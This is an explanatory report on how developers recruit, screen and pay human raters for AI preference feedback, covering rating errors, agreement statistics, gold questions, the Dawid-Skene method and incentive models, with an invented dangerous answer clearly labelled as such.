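# Recruiting, Screening and Paying Skilled Raters for AI Feedback

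## What raters of AI answers do and why their ratings differ

A rater is a person, paid or unpaid, who judges what an AI system has produced. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely on raters because nobody has written down a rule for what makes an answer good, but people can often recognise a good one. Developers use these judgements both to train a system and to test how well it works. In the standard task, the preference comparison, a rater sees two answers to one prompt (the user's question or instruction) and says which is better. People differ a great deal in how well they do this, and two raters can pick the same bad answer for unrelated reasons.

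### From one choice to a trained system

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reprints a question that a parent sent to HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer the public: "My 3 month old has a cough. When should I worry?" The baby is feeding well and has no fever. The doctor's short answer was that a baby who feeds vigorously and stays active is probably fine, but one who goes off feeding or struggles to breathe needs an examination soon. For comparison, we invented a long answer that is three times the length, kindly worded and neatly laid out. It tells the parent to see a doctor today about any cough at this age and to give a little honey in the meantime. The advice about honey is dangerous because honey can cause botulism in babies under a year old.

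A rater reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the resulting record as (x, y₁, y₂, Z): the prompt, the two answers, and a label Z that is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Developers collect many thousands of these records and use them to train a reward model, a second program that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

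P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* points out that the single number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty and much else.

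The AI system then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers in place of the rater, and a learning algorithm shifts the system towards the kind of answer that scores well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters often picked answers like the long one above, the finished system would write longer and kinder answers, and might also recommend the honey.

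InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model trained on these rankings predicted the same raters' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those raters agreed with one another (72.6%). It could not distinguish raters' mistakes from their preferences, so it reproduced both.

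Some developers now skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparison records. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes pipelines in which a language model does the ranking instead of people. Ranking by people is expensive, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists cost as one of the two main difficulties with comparison data. The other is that the comparisons need to cover answers from the model being trained, so a new model needs new ratings.

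Raters also write example answers for a system to imitate. InstructGPT's training began with such demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Raters score single answers against a checklist as well. On MOOVE, a clinician-run platform that *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses, doctors mark each answer from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. Raters also evaluate finished systems. *MedArena* (2026) describes a site where clinicians enter their own medical queries, see unlabelled answers from two randomly chosen models and say which they prefer. Their votes produce a ranking of ten models.

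### Four causes of an unhelpful rating

Suppose a rater picks the long answer, the one that includes honey. The recorded label is the same whatever the rater's reason, but the developer's best response depends on that reason.

The rater may not know that honey is dangerous to infants. That is a lack of competence, the ability to judge well when trying, and more effort does not make up for it. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians grade AI answers to 150 HealthTap questions, then showed laypeople a selection of them mixed with doctors' answers. The laypeople rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Models have improved since, but the finding is about how readers judge answers, and rarer mistakes in better prose are probably no easier to catch.

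In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked 94 American adults to mark several features of AI answers to people in distress, including where an answer endorsed the user's version of events, for instance by agreeing about who was to blame. By majority vote, the laypeople caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. That is 60%, though with so few instances the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

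Laypeople can still spot some inaccurate answers. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI medical advice, participants often identified inaccurate advice as incorrect, and a confident tone had little effect on them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study with ten laypeople and five physicians, had mixed results. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them as more accurate, but with Gemini, higher accuracy went with more lay trust. Developers therefore have to decide task by task how much they need experts. When a task requires expert knowledge, they can recruit people who have it or give other raters the missing facts.

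The rater may instead have known about honey but not read that far. Effort is how much care a rater takes on an item, and even a paediatrician may take little at the end of a long session. In Liu and colleagues' model, a rater either chooses as a careful person would or picks between the two answers at random, with equal probability. If 90% of careful raters would choose the short answer, a rater who takes care over only half the pairs chooses it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. Random choices make the ratings less reliable but don't systematically favour either answer, so a developer can partly make up for them by buying more ratings. Shorter sessions help, and pay that depends on quality may also help. Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of labels are unreliable in many preference datasets, but that figure does not separate tired raters from ignorant ones.

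A rater can also read both answers and still prefer the longer one because it looks more thorough. Clinicians can do this too. Across 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, Elhassan and colleagues found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. For about 5,000 of those comparisons, they also had checklist scores from the clinician who voted. In 46% of these, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 39% it scored no higher on accuracy.

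Those percentages overstate the problem because "no higher" includes ties, and when two answers are equally safe a doctor has to choose on some other ground. The preferred answer scored worse on harmlessness in only 4% of cases and on accuracy in 2%. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than the safety scores did, but completeness matters in medical advice. The more cautious conclusion is that a clinician's vote for the better answer often gives no information about which answer is safer, and that clinicians occasionally vote for an answer they have themselves marked as more harmful.

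Hiring experts or adding more raters does not stop raters from using shortcuts such as preferring longer answers. If a hundred raters all share that preference, their errors don't cancel out, and the result only looks more reliable. The solution has to come from the design of the task. One option is a checklist with a separate question about danger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluations that control for length, along with separate labels for style.

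Even if the long answer didn't mention honey, the two answers would still differ on whether a three-month-old with a cough and no other worrying signs should see a doctor today. One rater gives more weight to the rare serious case, another to avoiding needless alarm and crowded clinics. Their ratings can therefore differ even though both know the facts, have read carefully and have made no mistake.

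Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, documented this kind of split among three certified psychiatrists, who each scored 360 AI answers to mental health prompts using a shared scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers commonly want at least 0.40. The differences were consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and were widest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches: one prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third started from cultural context. Three raters are too few to show how common such splits are, but their ratings do show that expertise does not remove them.

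Averaging the three would train a system towards a compromise that none of them holds. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual pooling of everyone's judgements into one reward decides which interpretations the system can still learn from. What a developer should do instead depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time for, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about facts, which is a reason to choose them for expertise. Or they may hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public, in which case they should be a representative sample and the developer should expect them to disagree.

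Some disagreements between raters don't reflect different views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Clearer instructions would fix that. The paper also cites sixty years of survey research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are best left out or given little weight.

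Mistaking one cause for another leads to the wrong remedy. A bonus will not teach a rater about infant botulism, and a doctor who passes a medical exam may still click at random. The worst remedy is to dismiss anyone who disagrees with the majority, since the one rater who noticed the honey may be among the first dismissed.

### Agreement and luck

One way to check a rater is to see whether someone else gives the same answers. The agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two judges give the same rating, is easy to compute but can mislead, because two judges who ignore the items altogether will still agree some of the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025) give an example in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They ran two programs over 7,795 questions that people had written for chatbots, and each program flagged the questions it classed as controversial. Agreement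 between programs is calculated the same way as agreement between people.

| | Program 2: no flag | Program 2: flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: no flag | 6,720 | 988 | 7,708 |
| Program 1: flag | 23 | 64 | 87 |
| Total | 6,743 | 1,052 | 7,795 |

The programs agree on 6,720 + 64 questions, which is 87%. Nearly all of that comes from the fact that neither flags much. Program 1 leaves 98.9% of the questions unflagged and program 2 leaves 86.5%, so if each had scattered its flags at random they would still have agreed on about 85.7%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the judges achieved:

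κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857), or 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used with larger groups of raters.

If raters don't favour either side overall, they will agree half the time by chance. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, which is much less impressive than the raw figure. Agreement can be much higher. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two raters made the same choice on 110 of 120 pairs of health answers. Both favoured the same system, which raises chance agreement to about 56%, but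 kappa is still about 0.81. AI judges agreed with those raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are correct. Two parents who have never heard of infant botulism may agree perfectly on the long answer. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and focused so narrowly on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A low kappa is also ambiguous, since it can result from careless rating or from principled disagreement among psychiatrists.

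### Whom to admit and how to reward them

Anyone who collects ratings has to decide which raters to admit and keep. Developers can set a test before the work starts, and later mix in gold questions, whose right answers they already know, or show a rater the same item twice to check for self-consistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depended heavily on which raters were included, but not that the new verdicts were better.

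The other decision is how to pay the raters who are admitted. With a fixed payment per item, raters earn more by working faster. Paying extra for quality requires a way to measure it, and raters will then work towards that measure. If the bonus goes to those who match the majority, raters can earn it by guessing what others will pick, which favours long answers when the others like them.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these decisions. Mathematical models show what would follow if raters behaved in a stated way, while trials of screening and randomised experiments on pay test what real people do. Comparisons of paid workers with volunteers help to show how much pay matters. The records of AI developers and their suppliers show what firms have chosen, which may not be what works best. Evidence also comes from systems that collect ratings from their own users, where the task is to find good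 judges among people who did not apply to be raters.

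## Mathematical models of a rater's skill

A developer sees a rater's choices but not the competence or effort behind them. It has to infer both by comparing the choices with known right answers, an expert's choices, the rater's own earlier choices or other raters' choices. Simple probability models suggest that a meaningful result takes from about thirty to several thousand items, depending on the comparison. These figures assume that raters behave as the model says. Real raters probably depart from it most when the two answers they are comparing are close in quality.

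### Gold questions

Take a qualification test of ten gold questions with a pass mark of eight. If an applicant gets each question right with probability p, and one answer has no bearing on the next, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. An applicant who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93, and one who is right 70% of the time passes with probability 0.38.

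How well this filter works depends on who applies. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 200 are 90% accurate and 800 are 70% accurate. About 186 of the better raters and 306 of the weaker ones pass, so only 38% of those who pass are the better raters.

The developer can make the test stricter or longer. Requiring ten out of ten raises the share of better raters among those who pass to 76%, but it turns away 65% of the better applicants. A test of 50 questions with a pass mark of 40 also reaches 76%, and it turns away only 1% of the better applicants. A test needs about 40 questions to fail only 5% of better raters and pass only 5% of weaker ones. Even on a test of 100 questions, a rater who gets 80 right might have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%.

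Gold questions cost money, because somebody has to establish the answers and because raters spend time on them that could have gone to items the developer needs. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for projects in which people estimate numbers, such as prices. In their simplest model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise. The organiser measures each person's bias on k gold questions, subtracts it, and averages the r estimates of each ordinary item. The expected squared error is

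(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More gold questions shrink 1/k, but with a fixed workload they leave fewer estimates per ordinary item, so r falls too. The best k is close to the square root of the number of items each person handles, or about 20 out of 400. If the organiser also learns about people's biases from the ordinary items, by comparing people with one another, fewer gold questions will do. In a project with 10,000 ordinary items and as many people, the best number is about 4 out of 400.

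The square-root rule is meant to produce accurate averages, and it is a poor guide to whether a particular rater should stay. Distinguishing a rater who is 90% accurate from one who is 70% accurate takes 40 gold questions, twice as many as the 20 discussed here. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the rule and warns that if the pool of gold questions is small, the same ones recur and workers flag them.

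In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for gold questions in preference comparison tasks, which they then try with paid raters. The right answer should be nearly certain, since a careful rater who "misses" a debatable question looks careless. The question should also look like any other item.

How certain the answer should be depends on what carelessness is like, and the paper offers two models of it. In one, the rater flips a coin on some items, and the more certain the answer, the better a gold question exposes the coin flips. In the other, a less careful rater reads everything but registers only part of the difference in quality. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

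P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r₁ − r₂)))

where θ is effort, from 0 to 1. With a gap of 4 between the scores, a rater at full effort picks the better answer 98% of the time and a rater at half effort picks it 88% of the time. About 55 questions separate the two with 5% error each way. With a gap of 10, both raters are right more than 99% of the time, and separating them takes about 450 questions. A set made up only of blatant questions will therefore catch people who aren't reading and miss people who are skimming. Some of the questions ought to be merely clear.

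A wrong answer to a gold question does not show whether the rater lacked competence or effort. A good score in one subject also may not carry over to another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that the same person can be more expert in some parts of a task than in others. A rater who knows about feeding infants may know nothing about drug interactions, and a single score would hide this difference.

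### Agreement with an expert

Most preference comparisons have no known right answer, so the developer may ask an expert to rate a sample of the rater's items and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this with the rater described earlier, who flips a coin whenever care lapses. Take a single item. Let p be the share of careful raters who would choose the first answer, p_e the probability that the expert chooses it, and η (eta) the share of items over which this rater takes care. The rater then chooses the first answer with probability

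q = ½ + η(p − ½)

The rater and the expert agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second:

q·p_e + (1 − q)(1 − p_e) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

Now write c for the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) over all items. This gives

agreement rate = (1 + c·η) / 2

The quantity c is the strength of shared preference. It equals 1 if careful raters and the expert always make the same choice, and 0 if every item is a toss-up. If 77% of careful raters would choose one answer, and the expert would choose it with the same probability, c is about 0.3. A perfectly careful rater then agrees with the expert on 65% of items and a rater who flips coins agrees on 50%, so going from no effort to full effort raises agreement by fifteen percentage points.

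Values of c around 0.3 do occur. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal work that an AI model had produced at three intended levels of quality. Their individual choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time, so c was about 0.34 if the lawyers took care throughout and the intended order stands in for an expert's opinion. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another somewhat more often. Their kappa of about 0.45 corresponds to c = 0.45 if they took care over every item.

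To see what this means for checking, suppose the developer wants to distinguish a rater who takes care over 80% of items from one who takes care over all of them, with a 5% chance of error in each case. If the two would have agreement rates a₀ and a₁, the usual approximation for the number of items is

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(a₀(1 − a₀)) + √(a₁(1 − a₁))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

With c = 0.3 the two rates are 62% and 65%, and n is about 2,800.

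Liu and colleagues' own estimate is lower, at 100 to 500 expert-inspected items per rater on three of the four preference datasets they examined (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback). The number is much smaller on the fourth, Skywork, where one answer is usually plainly better. These figures are a lower bound for any test, and the agreement test needs more items. To calculate the bound, they assume the developer knows what share of careful people would choose each answer to every item, and so can give most weight to the clear items. A developer who only counts agreements doesn't know these shares. For three of the datasets, the shares come from AI models' scores rather than polls of people.

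For a rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check requires an expert to rate at least a few hundred of them. As Liu and colleagues remark, the company might as well hire the expert to do the rating, and then it has to find a way of checking the expert. Sending the expert only clear items reduces the number needed. If c rises to 0.9, that number falls from 2,800 to about 107, but the developer then learns only how the rater handles clear items and has to assume that the rater puts the same effort into the others.

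### The same item twice

Liu and colleagues prefer a self-consistency check. The rater sees some items a second time, and the developer counts how often the two choices match. Careless choices match half the time. Careful ones match unless the rater has no settled view of the item, and the model represents this with a number δ (delta), the chance that a careful rater ends up choosing at random on the second showing. Half of those random choices match anyway, so

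agreement with oneself = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c. When this multiplier is larger, effort changes the agreement rate more, and the number of items needed is roughly inversely proportional to its square. The table applies the earlier test to several cases, distinguishing 80% care from full care with 5% error each way.

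| Check | Multiplier | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 1 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions that careful raters never miss | 1 | 90% | 100% | 29 |
| Self-consistency, δ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 86% | 95% | 107 |
| Expert agreement, c = 0.45 | 0.45 | 68% | 72.5% | 1,100 |
| Self-consistency, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 64.4% | 68% | 1,900 |
| Expert agreement, c = 0.3 | 0.3 | 62% | 65% | 2,800 |

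With δ = 0.1, the developer needs 107 repeated items and doesn't have to pay an expert to inspect 2,800. It is unclear whether δ is really that small. Liu and colleagues ran simulations without real raters, and the contracts they built on the check mostly assume δ = 0.02.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) points the other way. Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 judgements of chatbot answers to their own questions, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated strong preferences more often (74%) than slight ones (59%). The sample is very small, and the figures may be somewhat low because a switch to "about the same" did not count as a match. But if those people were taking full care, δ was 0.64, and the check would need about 1,900 items.

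The check's large advantage over the expert also depends on careful raters rarely changing their choices when they see an item again. Suppose careful raters split 77 to 23 over which answer is better. In Liu and colleagues' model with a small δ, the split is between people, each of whom would make the same choice tomorrow. The split could also be within each person, with every rater wavering and picking the first answer 77% of the time. A careful rater would then repeat a choice on only 65% of items (0.77² + 0.23²), 1 − δ would drop to about 0.3, and the check would need as many items as comparison with the expert does. Real disagreement is presumably a mixture of the two, and the 68% figure suggests that wavering makes up a good part of it.

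The formula also assumes that a rater who is careful with an item the first time is careful the second time, which may overstate the number of items the check needs. If attention varies independently between the two times, the two choices carry a real signal only when the rater was careful both times, so η² replaces η. With δ = 0.1, the number of items then falls from 107 to about 41.

Some items are no use for measuring any rater's skill. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The scores probably varied because there was so little to judge. Repeated items work best when a careful person would have a firm opinion about them and enough time has passed that the rater won't just remember the first choice.

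The most serious limitation of self-consistency is that it measures effort but barely measures competence. A parent who doesn't know that honey is dangerous to babies will both times choose the answer that recommends it, and get a perfect score. A rater who always picks the longer answer will too. A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer also passes, unless the developer swaps the two answers on the second showing, which makes that rater contradict every earlier choice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who consistently misreads what the developer means by "helpful" can also pass.

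It therefore makes sense to combine the check with gold questions. A rater who fails the gold questions but is highly consistent probably needs facts or clearer instructions, while one who fails both is more likely to be rushing. Dropping inconsistent raters can also shift the results in one direction. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' datasets, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If some of those raters were careful but torn, dropping them would leave their point of view out of the results.

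### The Dawid-Skene method

A developer can also learn about raters from one another, with no right answers and no expert. The standard method comes from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and nobody knows the true response. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. Suppose several raters each mark a large set of medical answers as dangerous or safe. The method then goes like this:

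1. Make a first guess about every answer. A common choice is the share of raters who marked it dangerous, so an answer that two out of three raters flagged starts at 0.67.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and work out each rater's error rates. To find how often a rater flags dangerous answers, add up the probabilities of danger for the answers the rater flagged, and divide by the sum for all the answers the rater saw. Do the same for safe answers. The average probability across all answers gives the overall share that are dangerous.
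3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability for each answer. Multiply the overall share of dangerous answers by the probability that each rater would have given the mark they gave if the answer were dangerous. Do the same for "safe", then rescale the two products so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Written as a formula, step 3 is

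P(true label is k | all marks) ∝ π_k × θ₁(k, mark₁) × θ₂(k, mark₂) × …

where π_k is the overall share of items with true label k and θ_j(k, mark) is the probability that rater j gives that mark to such an item.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overturns a majority. Applied to medical answers, their numbers are as follows. A fifth of all answers are dangerous. Rater A flags 75% of dangerous answers but also 40% of safe ones, rater B flags 65% and 30%, and rater C flags 90% and 20%. A and B flag a certain answer and C does not. The two products are

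- dangerous: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- safe: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability that the answer is dangerous is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters flagged it. It is this low partly because A and B, who flagged the answer, raise many false alarms, while C, who did not, rarely misses a real danger. The rarity of dangerous answers also lowers the probability, but it would be only 34% even if half of all answers were dangerous.

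The method also handles some unusual raters well. Someone who flags 90% of answers whether they are dangerous or not has no effect on the result. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, because the method reverses their marks. Raw accuracy would misjudge such people, which is why Quizz, a system that looks for knowledgeable volunteers, scores people by the information in their answers. But the method works only if the raters as a group lean towards the truth, because it can't separate truth from error when too many of them are systematically wrong.

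Scoring one rater against the majority of the others gives a rough estimate of how many items it takes to learn a rater's accuracy this way. If nine others are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A rater who is right 90% of the time then agrees with that majority on 82% of items, and a rater who is right 70% of the time agrees on 66%. Telling the two apart takes about 78 items, compared with about 40 gold questions. With only three others, it takes about 180 items.

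The results on real data can be good. Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 people label each use of a word with its dictionary sense, and the method gave most items a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The labels cost less than half as much as those from the conventional approach. But the certainty is the method's own estimate, so its accuracy depends on the method's assumptions.

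### Many raters or a few good ones

Having more raters judge each item can make up for lower individual skill. The majority vote of nine raters who are each right 70% of the time can be right 90% of the time, matching a single rater with 90% accuracy. The number of raters needed rises quickly as their accuracy falls. With raters who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right only 73% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 40 raters. If each rater is right less than 50% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate.

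Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the price. With the 50-question test described earlier, a developer has to test about five applicants to admit one of the better kind, which takes 250 test answers. Each item that this rater handles alone saves eight ordinary ratings, so if test answers cost the same as ratings, the testing pays for itself after about 31 items. This estimate favors screening because it ignores that about a quarter of those who pass are still the weaker kind and that better raters may charge more. Even so, screening is probably still worthwhile for a rater who will do thousands of items.

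*Cheaper and Better* (2015) reached a similar conclusion in a simulation with 31 workers, 1,000 items with two possible labels and 10 gold questions. Its selection method chose fewer than ten workers and produced more accurate labels than hiring as many top scorers as the budget allowed. The method did better partly because it marked down workers whose scores were uncertain. The simulated workers were right only about 53% of the time on average, so choosing among them helped a lot, and it would help less with a stronger pool.

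The developer can also keep every rater and give some votes more weight. If raters err independently and wrong answers are equally likely in both directions, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A 90% rater then gets a weight of 2.2 and a 70% rater 0.85, so a 90% rater outvotes two 70% raters but not three. In simulations with six independent judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that weights learned in the style of Dawid and Skene beat a plain majority when the judges differed in quality. When all the judges were strong, both methods came close to the maximum.

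### When raters make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that raters err independently. Suppose instead that each rater is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads most people. The advice about honey could be such an item. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority vote of nine raters is now right on 80% of items instead of 90%, and a majority vote of nine thousand does no better, because it gets nearly all of the misleading items wrong.

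*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. If shared influences make raters less accurate on some items but never push them below 50%, a large enough majority still finds the truth, only more slowly. If they do push raters below 50% on some items, no number of raters makes up for it. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent raters a group is worth. For n raters whose errors have an average correlation of γ (gamma),

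effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/γ. When the correlation γ is 0.1, the vote of a thousand raters is about as steady as that of ten independent raters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to AI judges, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The errors of nine AI models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

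People did better but were still far from independent. On three datasets, Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, that implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, so an unlimited number of such people would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent raters. The estimate is rough because it is based on ten labels drawn at random from the pooled answers, without tracking particular people. Still, it suggests that most of the benefit of extra raters comes from the first few.

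The Dawid-Skene method recovers little of the accuracy lost when raters' errors are correlated. On Kohli's main dataset it was slightly less accurate than a plain majority (70.7%), and across four datasets it closed at most about a tenth of the gap between the actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. This is to be expected, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If one paediatrician rates alongside eight parents who have never heard of infant botulism, the method will count the paediatrician's objections to honey as errors. Gold questions on the subject would show that the paediatrician was right, which is a strong reason to include at least a few, even when agreement between raters is easy to calculate.

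### Close comparisons

When two answers are almost equally good, several assumptions fail together, including the assumption that there is a right answer. Gold questions and the Dawid-Skene method both require one, but if careful people split 55 to 45, neither choice is a mistake. Dawid-Skene still attributes the split to error, so it assigns a high error rate to a rater who consistently holds a minority view. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about safety and engagement would run into this problem, though each might do well on a self-consistency check.

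Another assumption is that a rater is equally accurate on every item. GLAD, a successor to Dawid-Skene described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), relaxes this assumption. In GLAD, the probability that a rater labels an item correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is near zero, every rater is close to guessing, so a wrong label does little to lower the estimate of a rater's ability. GLAD handles difficulty better, but it still assumes that difficult items have a true label.

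The independence assumption is also weakest here. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the Dawid-Skene model treats raters' responses as independent once the true label is fixed. But when two answers are hard to tell apart on substance, length and layout are likely to decide the choice, pushing many raters the same way. This also undermines the assumption that careless raters choose at random, because raters who skim and pick the longer answer will agree with each other, and perhaps with the expert, far more often than if they flipped a coin.

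Even if all these assumptions held, close comparisons would be nearly useless for judging raters. On items where careful people and the expert both split 55 to 45, c is 0.01. A rater who takes care on every item then agrees with the expert on 50.5% of them, and a rater who takes care on 80% of them agrees on 50.4%. It would take about 2.7 million items to tell the two raters apart. Developers should therefore check raters on clear items, because disagreeing with the expert on a close one is almost no evidence of poor work.

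## Mathematical models of pay and effort

A rater's pay can also depend on checks of their work. Economists study this arrangement with the principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the developer) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly. The developer sees only a noisy measure of quality, such as a score on ten gold questions. The rater knows how pay depends on that measure, and weighs the extra pay against the time and concentration that careful work takes. The developer sets the terms first, so it has to anticipate how the rater will respond.

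### A five-hour shift

Suppose a developer pays a piece rate of $0.50 an item. In a five-hour shift, a rater who reads everything carefully finishes 50 items and earns $25, while a rater who skims finishes 150 and earns $75. Reading carefully therefore costs the rater $50 a shift.

The developer now adds a performance bonus B for passing a check. If a careful rater passes with probability p₁ and a careless one with probability p₀, care pays better when

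25 + p₁B > 75 + p₀B, which means B > 50 / (p₁ − p₀)

If a rater on the ten-question test described earlier is right 90% of the time with care and 70% without it, these probabilities are 0.93 and 0.38, so the bonus must exceed about $91. With a stronger check, where they are 0.99 and 0.05, a bonus of about $53 is enough.

Careful work therefore costs more when the check is weak. The careful rater's expected pay is about $110 a shift ($2.19 an item) with the weak check and $78 ($1.55 an item) with the strong one. In both cases, $75 of this matches what a rater paid by the item could earn by skimming. The rest is needed to offset the chance that a careless rater wins the bonus by luck.

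Dropping the piece rate may be cheaper still. A flat $15 an hour also comes to $75 a shift, or $1.50 for each careful item, and a rater who skims no longer earns more. Skimming is less tiring, so the developer must still check the work, but a bonus only has to outweigh the tedium of careful reading, not $50 of lost earnings.

### Why raters aim just above the pass mark

The stronger check takes about 60 gold questions, which is more than a careful rater finishes in a shift. The developer could put ten in each of six shifts and pay one bonus of $320 for getting at least 48 right. That is about $53 a shift, just enough to make six careful shifts pay as well as six careless ones. But the rater can also work carefully in some shifts and carelessly in others. The table gives the expected earnings for this scheme and for one with a higher pass mark.

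| Careless shifts out of six | Chance of bonus, pass mark 48 | Expected earnings, $320 bonus | Chance of bonus, pass mark 53 | Expected earnings, $400 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | $468 | 75% | $451 |
| 1 | 95% | $505 | 44% | $376 |
| 2 | 82% | $511 | 19% | $325 |
| 3 | 58% | $485 | 6% | $324 |
| 6 | 6% | $468 | under 1% | $450 |

With a pass mark of 48, the rater does best by skimming through two shifts, because careful work throughout would give about 54 right answers, which is more than the rater needs. A pass mark of 53 leaves almost no margin, so the rater does best by working carefully in every shift, and the developer pays slightly less. However, a rater who does so still misses a $400 bonus one time in four.

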